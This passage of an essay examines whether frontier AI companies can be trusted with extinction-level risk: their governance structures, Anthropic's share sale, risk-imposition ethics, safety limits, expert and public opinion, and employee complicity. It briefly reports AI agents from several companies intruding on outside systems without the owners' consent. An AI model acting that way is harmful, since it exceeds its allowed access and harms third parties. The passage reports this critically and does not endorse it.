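Commercial pressure is easy to allege and hard to prove. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said when he resigned in September 2026 that the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety, as Fortune (2026) reported. That is a well-placed witness's opinion, but it doesn't identify a decision that would otherwise have gone the other way. A few other cases do better:

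- In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week to keep to a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.
- Before the flattering update of April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released it, and later wrote that this had been the wrong call.
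- Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The newsletter item *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* gives the reasoning that a company bound by such a promise would fall behind the others while doing little to lower the overall risk.

The flattering update is the best-documented case, because OpenAI published its own account of how users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts. The update did limited harm. The dropped promise matters more, and the company that made it gave competition as a reason for dropping it.

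Developers have also turned money down. When Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, an executive estimated the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The company was then taking in about $5 billion a year. Its dispute with the Department of War put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, as well as business from other government contractors, who might have had to stop using Claude. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it improved its safeguards. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible case that it is safe.

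A company that cared only about profit might not have made these sacrifices. But each one cost the company that made it a small part of its income. No leading developer has yet given up so much that it lost its place at the frontier.

### OpenAI's profit cap and foundation

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything more would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap addressed only the extreme case in which AI made its owners enormously rich. Below the cap, investors still had the usual financial reasons to want growth.

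OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft kept about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also gets more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If AI makes OpenAI extremely valuable, most of the gains will now go to private investors.

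The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop a release. But nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start, so they would mostly be overruling themselves. Staff can also defeat a board's decision by threatening to leave, as they did after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. One requires directors to consider the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) in June thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the conditions if they interfered with its own share sale.

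Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued it in 2024 for abandoning the charitable purpose he had funded. In May 2026, a California jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The restructuring therefore stands, but because the jury decided the case on timing, the verdict is poor evidence that OpenAI kept its promises.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

The first control at Anthropic is its status as a public benefit corporation. In practice, this permits directors to put safety first more than it requires them to. Delaware law lets directors balance profit against other aims in almost any way a reasonable person could defend. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over that balance, so people harmed or endangered by an AI system cannot. A company can also give up the status, as Musk's xAI, which started as a public benefit corporation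 in 2023, had done by May 2024.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. Anthropic describes it in the prospectus as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees choose their own successors. As of October, the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Its main power is to choose directors, so it can act on a dangerous decision only through people who may already have approved that decision.

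The founders have a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. If most of them can't agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg explains that the share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

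It is less clear who can overrule the trust. Fortune reported that before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. In October, loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's founding agreement was not public. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trustees. That protects the company from impatient investors but gives final authority to people who own many shares themselves.

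| Control | What it does | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | Limited the first investors to 100 times their money | OpenAI's board, which agreed to drop it |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints directors and can stop a release | Its own board; in practice, staff who threaten to leave |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Lets directors put safety before profit | The directors, who decide the balance |
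| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors | Founders and employees acting together |
| Founders' pledges | Each Anthropic founder promises to give away 80% of their shares | A founder who changes their mind before giving |
| Public Benefit Fund | Holds about 5% of Anthropic's stock for good causes | Nobody needs to, because its shares carry no general votes |

The pledges and the fund do less to restrain a company than they seem to. A founder who gives away 80% of $20 billion still has $4 billion. More importantly, a generous founder has another reason to want a high share price, because it means more money for good causes. Anthropic's fund held shares worth about $70 billion at the sale price, so a 10% fall would cost its charities $7 billion. OpenAI's foundation has the same incentive through its 26% stake. Giving the profits away makes the developer's motives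 more admirable and its success more useful, but it doesn't weaken the reasons to move fast.

Most other developers have weaker controls. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and no trust oversees him. DeepSeek's founder financed its growth through his hedge fund, so the company did not need outside investors, but this left him in charge alone.

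### The share sale as a test

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. If its structure works as intended, the sale should have raised money without giving investors control or making it harder for the company to slow down.

The first condition seems to hold. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public sale raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares the underwriters bought, and that seven suppliers and partners bought another $26 billion of nonvoting stock. Anthropic warned ordinary shareholders in the prospectus that they generally can't affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". They can't force the company to cut its safety tests or to keep them, so the public gained a financial interest in Anthropic without becoming a check on it.

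Anthropic can afford a delay of some months but is much less able to afford a long stop. Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion after costs. With the $131 billion it already had, that makes about $248 billion, enough for three and a half years of payments at the coming year's rate even if every customer left. But the same money covers little more than a quarter of its total commitments. The trust and the founders' special share protect Anthropic from its shareholders, who can only sell if they have no votes, but not from suppliers, who can demand payment under their contracts.

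In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's stock because the company has to weigh humanity's interests against theirs. The stock closed its second day of trading at $88.91, 7% above the sale price. Nobody knows what an identical company without the mission would have fetched, but the demand suggests that investors either don't expect safety to cost them much or think a reputation for it attracts customers. Mowshowitz found little in the prospectus to worry them, since it played down how much the company would pay for safety and presented most of Amodei's pacing plan as something the whole industry must do together.

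The sale has shown that investors will accept having no control over Anthropic, but it is still unclear whether the people who control the company will accept a large loss. A better test will come when Anthropic's safeguards fall behind its models while a payment is due.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a protest against the sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic unsafe and power-seeking. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

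About 430 people had signed by the evening of November 19, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). Besides the accelerationists and supporters of a pause mentioned earlier, they included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on contracts. Jeff McMahan, whose example of the firefighter's net appeared above, signed too. Some signatories are in the AI business, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

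Anthropic had already answered similar charges when Coxon resigned. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company's safeguards are among the strongest in the industry and that it has always been open about the risks. After the sale, the company told Nolan it wants to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and said it remains true to that vision.

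The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Anthropic compares itself with other developers, while the statement compares Anthropic with its own warnings, so both could be right. The factual charges vary in strength. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair because it published the policy. The prospectus does describe self-improving AI as central to the company's success. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving, because a law that suits a company can still be a good one.

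The statement gives no evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or Google. It acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic sells itself as the safe one. This complaint is more about honesty than danger, but it matters for the capital argument. If a reputation for safety helps raise $117 billion, a company has a strong financial reason to look safe, and investors can't easily tell whether it is.

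### Who else could build it

The capital argument shows at most that donors cannot pay for frontier AI. Governments can. The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in the coming year is about 1% of what the US federal government spends annually. There are four main alternatives to a private company:

| Form | Money | Safety | Accountability | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Enough for research, not to lead | No investors to hurry it, but it may still want to be first | Its own board and the attorneys general | Low while it stays behind the leaders |
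| State project | Ample, if the legislature agrees | No need for sales, but rivalry with other states and pressure from politicians | Voters and courts, unless the project is secret | Very high |
| International laboratory | Ample, if several rich states pay | Its members have no reason to race one another | The member states, which may disagree | Shared between governments, but held in one place |
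| Public-private partnership | Public and private | Depends on what the contract rewards | Split, so each side can blame the other | High, in one government and a few companies |

A state project would remove the profit motive but not the pressure to hurry. NASA had no shareholders, but in January 1986 managers anxious about the schedule launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after a contractor's engineers warned that the seals on its boosters might fail in the cold. Seven people died. Secrecy can make things worse. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat for more than a decade. A company that hid a similar accident would at least risk lawsuits and a government investigation. A state that alone had superintelligence would also endanger its own citizens, as accelerationists fear.

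An international laboratory is the best option for reducing racing, because it would slow everyone who joined, much like the common rule in Gan's model. CERN, Altman's example of such an institution, has kept its members together since 1954, but its budget is only about $1.5 billion a year. Anthropic alone owes more than forty times that in the coming year. ITER, the multinational fusion reactor, is closer in cost but many years late. Delay would be less of a problem for a laboratory meant to slow AI development, provided that countries outside it were slow too.

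Public-private partnerships already exist in dangerous fields. The US government owns the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, and a company formed by the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel and others runs it for a fee. The contractor earns nothing extra by building more warheads. A similar contract for frontier AI could pay for safety research and let the government decide when to train a larger model.

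*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, argues that private contractors try harder than public employees to cut costs because they keep the savings. This is good when a contract can specify the quality of the work, but dangerous when it can't. A contract can require a developer to run a particular test, but nobody yet knows how to specify everything that would make a superintelligence safe. This favours public ownership of the riskiest work. However, the paper also finds that private ownership has the advantage where innovation matters most, as it does in frontier AI.

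One compromise is to leave ordinary products to companies and move only the training of the most dangerous models into a public or international laboratory. Companies could then sell what the laboratory judged safe, but they would lose the chance to gain an advantage by building those models first, which is most of what their investors are paying for. Developers have also contracted for years of computing power, expecting to keep training larger models, so a government that took over the training would probably have to take over many of those contracts.

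## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

A nonprofit or a government that built frontier AI would still endanger billions of people without asking them. This is risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. It may violate people's rights even when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire, and betting on the outcome and giving the stranger half the winnings wouldn't change that.

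Expected-value calculations, such as those that weigh the losses from delay, leave this out because they add up gains and losses regardless of who they fall on. The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. Sending in the only qualified repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying. Letting the gas out would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, so on average ten would die. Sending the repairman would lead to fewer expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to the repairman.

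Frontier AI doesn't single out one victim like this. Its unfairness lies more in who stands to gain. Hansson points out that it makes a moral difference whether people risk their own lives or somebody else's to earn a fortune. Anthropic's founders, for example, are now billionaires. They risk their own lives too, but they chose to, and most of the people they put at risk own no shares in any AI company.

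### Why a ban on all risk goes too far

The strictest version of the objection is that people's right not to be killed includes a right that nobody does anything that might kill them. Hansson replies that such a right would make society impossible. Driving through a town slightly raises everyone's chance of dying there, and so does heating a house with coal.

One could instead forbid only risks above a certain probability. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that such a threshold is hard to justify within traditional theories of rights, because they set no minimum size of harm and treat stealing even a penny as a violation. A society can still choose a limit for practical reasons, as it does with speed limits, but these theories don't specify what the limit should be.

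Consent seems more promising, but requiring everyone's actual consent would give each person a veto, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". One objector among 8.2 billion people could stop frontier AI, and a cancer patient might claim a veto over a pause because it would take away a chance of a cure.

Philosophers often ask what risks people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this yields an answer, because reasonable people deal with uncertainty differently. A cautious person might refuse any chance of extinction, while a bolder one might accept a 5% chance in exchange for a cure for ageing.

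### Compensation, fair exchange and reasonable rejection

Nozick would let people do many risky things if they compensated anyone they harmed. But he thought a society could forbid acts that would leave everyone afraid, even if people knew they would be compensated for any harm. He also thought that people who gain safety from a ban sometimes owe compensation to those it restricts. If the law stops a man with epilepsy from driving, the other road users should help with the cost of his taxis. Nozick didn't extend this duty to people who want to play Russian roulette on others, and a company forbidden to build superintelligence seems closer to them than to the man with epilepsy.

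A developer could not compensate anyone after human extinction, but it could in principle pay people beforehand for bearing the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, the payment for a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death would be $10,000 a year. Paying that to every American would cost about $3.4 trillion a year, or about fifty times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anyone who would have turned down the money would still have a complaint, because they never agreed to the risk.

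*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) proposes a fair exchange of risks. It holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving passes this test fairly well, because drivers endanger one another but all get to travel, and people who don't drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

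Frontier AI is hard to justify as a fair exchange of risks and benefits. A farmer in Malawi who never uses a chatbot poses no comparable danger to an AI company's shareholders in California, and she may get little in return for the danger they impose on her. The exchange would be fairer if she received cheap medicines that AI helped develop, though a slower and safer course might have given her the same medicines.

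Contractualism, which the philosopher Thomas Scanlon developed, holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. It compares individual complaints instead of adding them up, so a million small benefits can't outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about when to assess the complaints. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists look at what happens to the people who end up harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante version has trouble explaining what the victims of useful but risky activities are owed, because if taking the risk was in everyone's interest beforehand, the victims seem to have no complaint.

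To apply the ex ante test to delaying AI, suppose that a one-year delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Suppose also that, without the delay, AI would save everyone who would otherwise die that year and leave them with a normal remaining lifespan. A ten-year-old American has about a 0.01% chance of dying in a year, and an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance.

| | Ten-year-old | 80-year-old |
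|---|---|---|
| Change in chance of survival from the delay | Gains 0.99 points | Loses 4 points |
| Years of life normally left | About 70 | About 9 |
| Average change in lifespan | Gains about 8 months | Loses about 4 months |

The old person could lose a greater chance of survival, but the child could lose more years of life. Contractualists would have to decide which loss matters more before they could say whose objection is reasonable. If AI also extended the old person's life by centuries, the case against delay would become much stronger. The ex post test doesn't settle the question either, because a person who dies in an AI catastrophe and one who dies while waiting for a cure both lose their lives.

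None of these theories forbids frontier AI outright, but each requires something that developers haven't yet provided, whether payment, a fair share of the benefits, or a justification addressed to the people who have the most to lose.

### A 1% risk and the British safety limit

A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive means an average of 82 million deaths. Spread evenly over ten years, it gives each person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed each year. Regulators have had to decide whether an industry may impose risks of this size. The best-known British guidance is *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator.

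| What the limit applies to | Limit per year | The 1% example by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death so low that it usually needs little further action | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times higher |
| Death of a member of the public exposed "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times higher |
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | About equal |
| Accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | 5 times higher, with everyone dead |

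HSE regards a risk above its limit for the public as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Over ten years, that limit amounts to a total risk of about 0.1%. McGreevy (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* that an Anthropic researcher put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. That would be more than a hundred times the limit.

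The comparison is useful but rough. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and says the limits "rarely bite" because most industries are much safer. In the late 1990s, the public's risk of death from using gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says its own framework doesn't replace or contradict the guidance. The figures for AI are opinions, unlike those for gas pipes and reactors. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, objects to how people use such targets even in ordinary industry.

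The limit for an individual also doesn't account for everyone dying at once. HSE's limit for large accidents does, but HSE designed it for single industrial sites. If its acceptable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that killed everyone would have to happen less than once in 820 billion years. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so no developer could show that it met this standard.

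A developer's best reply is that AI might make people safer overall. HSE gives the example of electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more. If AI cut the world's yearly death rate from 0.76% to 0.5%, the average person would be safer even with an extra 0.1% risk of extinction. But electricity had already saved many lives when HSE wrote this, and it cannot kill everyone in one accident. A company could also say that it creates only part of the total risk, but if five developers each created an equal share of the 1 in 1,000, each would still impose twice the limit for the public.

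Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations persuaded them that it wouldn't. William Saunders, who spent three years on alignment at OpenAI, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. He would also want benefits perhaps ten times as large as the risks, to allow for mistakes in the calculation.

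### What experts estimate

People can't give informed consent to a risk that nobody can measure. The largest surveys of AI researchers show widespread concern but little agreement. In a 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 respondents gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

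These answers depend a lot on wording. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, gave a higher median answer of 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more likely. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey.

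A 2024 follow-up survey covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. This is good evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products, but weaker evidence for any particular probability of such an outcome.

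The average answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% when almost the same question was put to the audience of a public event at Harvard. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Prominent individuals' estimates differ even more. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Musk at about 20%, and the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, who now runs an AI company, thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner also cites a survey of 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if business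 continues as it is. That figure includes catastrophes much smaller than extinction.

Some experts have recently become more worried. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI before founding a research nonprofit, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

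Hansson argues that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the main part of the risk. He gives the example of a person who checks a revolver and finds it empty. They can say they know it is empty and still reasonably refuse to let someone point it at their head and pull the trigger. Likewise, people don't have to prove LeCun wrong before they object to a gamble with their lives.

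### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to a comparison of five national polls from 2026 (Hendrix, 2026).

| Pollster and month | Sample | What it asked | Too fast, slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) |
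| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep going or speed up | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% |

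The share of people who wanted to stop AI development was more than twice as high in Quinnipiac's poll as in CBS News', though the two polls took place within two weeks of each other. Quinnipiac's question mentioned powerful systems and proposed stopping only until someone could evaluate their safety, which makes stopping sound more reasonable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that people were optimistic about AI's scientific advances but worried about jobs. Many people oppose the current speed of development, but far fewer want to end it altogether.

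These polls are weak evidence about consent. None of them asked whether people would accept a specific chance of death in return for specific benefits. They also covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon signed it, and more than 100,000 people had joined them by the end of the year. A petition can't show what most people think, but the institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

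Requiring public buy-in partly solves the problem with vetoes, because broad support is enough and not everyone has to agree. The statement does not specify how to measure that support or whether a majority in one country could accept the risk on behalf of people in another.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

If any one of several groups can impose a risk on everyone, the group most optimistic about the outcome decides whether everyone faces it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

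Suppose a project would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Several companies estimate its value, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 1, and a company goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. A single company has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With two companies, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 29%, with five it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. This can happen even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. If five companies had to decide by majority vote, the chance of the project going ahead would fall to 3%.

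The danger in practice depends on how independent developers' errors are. Developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap. If they all made the same error, the chance that at least one of ten companies goes ahead would be no higher than the chance that a single company does. But founders of AI companies are not a random sample, because anyone who judged the risk too great had a reason not to start a company.

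The unilateralist's curse is most relevant to steps that nobody has yet taken, such as handing all AI research to AI systems. Once one company has gone ahead, the others can no longer prevent the project by staying out. Before taking such a step, a developer that took the curse seriously would ask why others had held back and give their judgment some weight. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to the group, for instance by voting or by following the median estimate.

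Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If any one of ten authorities could block a useful technology, the most pessimistic one would decide whether it went ahead. Majority rule avoids both extremes, but someone still has to decide who gets a vote.

### Who can agree on everyone's behalf

In September 2026, Amodei's call for pacing raised the question of whether AI companies should set the speed at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that his commercial ambitions come first. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and expects the company to revise them if they hindered it.

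Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from the company's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

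Conflicts of interest like these are a good reason not to rely on evaluators alone. But the comparison with Arthur Andersen goes too far, since METR published an unflattering review of Anthropic's claims even though the company could have vetoed it. Amodei also wants governments to enforce much of his plan, though Karpf would say that this still lets a company design its own regulation.

Developers can reply that elected governments know about the danger and have let development proceed. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Citizens usually accept risks through their representatives, and a company that obeys the law doesn't normally need to ask each person. On this view, executives who stopped on their own would be overruling an elected president, which would be less democratic than continuing.

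This is a serious reply, but letting something happen isn't the same as approving it. HSE's limit for large accidents shows what approval can look like. It came from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the risk just tolerable. No legislature appears to have considered an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI and decided that it was low enough.

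Voters also have little confidence in the people who would decide. In the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. An American president can't consent for Indians or Nigerians, and children can't vote anywhere. Even the AI systems may be unable to consent to what developers do to them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that if some systems merit moral consideration, confining them and altering their goals to align them could seriously wrong them.

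Saunders proposes that developers seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. At a minimum, people without large amounts of money or power at stake should take part in the decision. He recalls a senior OpenAI executive asking him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release a system in the company's most dangerous category. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such systems unless it could first reduce the risk. But its chief executive still had the main say over whether a system was safe enough.

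Many people inside the companies want a public authority to have more control. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Their request partly matches Karpf's position, since they want government help in developing the means to slow down, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

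### Harms that people already bear

Developers sometimes suggest that people would accept the risks of AI if they understood its benefits. How developers have treated people in smaller matters is some evidence of whether they would respect a refusal.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A judge had ruled that training models on lawfully bought books was fair use, which doesn't require permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement resembles the compensation Nozick describes, because the authors received money after the company had used their work. Authors whose books Anthropic had bought and scanned received nothing from it, although some of them would also have refused permission.

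Lost work is harder to assess. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Other causes may have contributed, and the Danish study described earlier found no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Losing a job to a better product usually doesn't violate anyone's rights. Candle makers, for example, had no right to stop electric lighting. But an illustrator has a stronger complaint if the model that replaces her was trained on her drawings without her permission.

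Data centres burden the people who live near them, whether or not those people use AI. xAI ran gas turbines without air permits at its data centre in Memphis, close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. The company's defenders said that temporary turbines didn't need permits, and in July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines. Electricity customers can also pay for data centres far from where they live. The independent monitor of PJM, a power grid serving 13 American states, said that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of one auction for future generating capacity. That is about $140 for each person the grid serves.

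AI agents have also harmed outsiders directly, as in the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models described earlier. Hendrix notes that agents run by Meta have intruded on outside systems too. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part in the companies' tests.

Most of these harms are small compared with extinction, and developers could fix many of them by licensing the work they train on and paying for all the power plants and transmission lines their data centres need. This would make their claim to act for everyone's benefit more credible, but it wouldn't give anyone a say in whether developers take the risk of extinction.

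## The responsibility of employees

Employees of frontier developers are among the few people who can refuse to take part in the gamble of building frontier AI. If building it is wrong, helping to build it may be wrong too, but many employees who fear the technology think they can do more good by staying.

### George's job offer

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job keeps her away from their small children. An older chemist offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who would push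 the research forward faster.

Unlike Glover's weapons scientist, whose refusal makes no difference, George would make things worse by refusing the job, because his family would stay poor and the weapons would arrive sooner. Anyone who judges acts only by their consequences should therefore conclude that George ought to take it, but Williams doubts that this could be right.

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes, separates two complaints in Williams's discussion. One is that judging by consequences makes people responsible for too much, including what others do. If George refuses, the keen chemist's work counts against him as if George had done it himself. The other complaint, which Williams emphasizes more, concerns integrity. George has built his life around his commitment to opposing these weapons. A theory that requires him to abandon it whenever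 other people's plans mean that doing so would have better consequences leaves him with no commitments of his own.

Integrity better explains why George may refuse the job than why he must, since the weapons' victims gain nothing from his integrity. Integrity can also be a reason to take a job in AI, since someone who has spent years trying to make AI safe might be true to that commitment by joining a developer.

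The keen rival is also less relevant to AI than he seems. George's taking the job helps only if he works more slowly than his rival would. A capabilities researcher, whose job is to make models more powerful, can't work slowly on purpose for long without cheating the employer or getting fired.

### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give a more detailed account of what is wrong with helping. Their measure of blame for contributing to someone else's wrong is roughly

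responsibility × badness × contribution + responsibility × shared purpose

Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily, and on what they knew or should have known. Badness is how serious the wrong is. The formula shows how its parts interact, though nobody can put exact numbers into it. If a gang tricks a cleaner into opening a door, the cleaner is not responsible and so not to blame. Someone who knowingly helps is to blame even if they don't want the wrong to happen, and more to blame if they do.

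Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution partly by how essential it is. It can be essential however events unfold, or only if they unfold in a particular way. This distinction answers the excuse that someone else would have done the work. A weapon that uses George's discovery depends on George, even though his rival might have discovered the same thing.

Applied to three jobs at a frontier developer, the account gives these results:

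| | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher | Salesperson |
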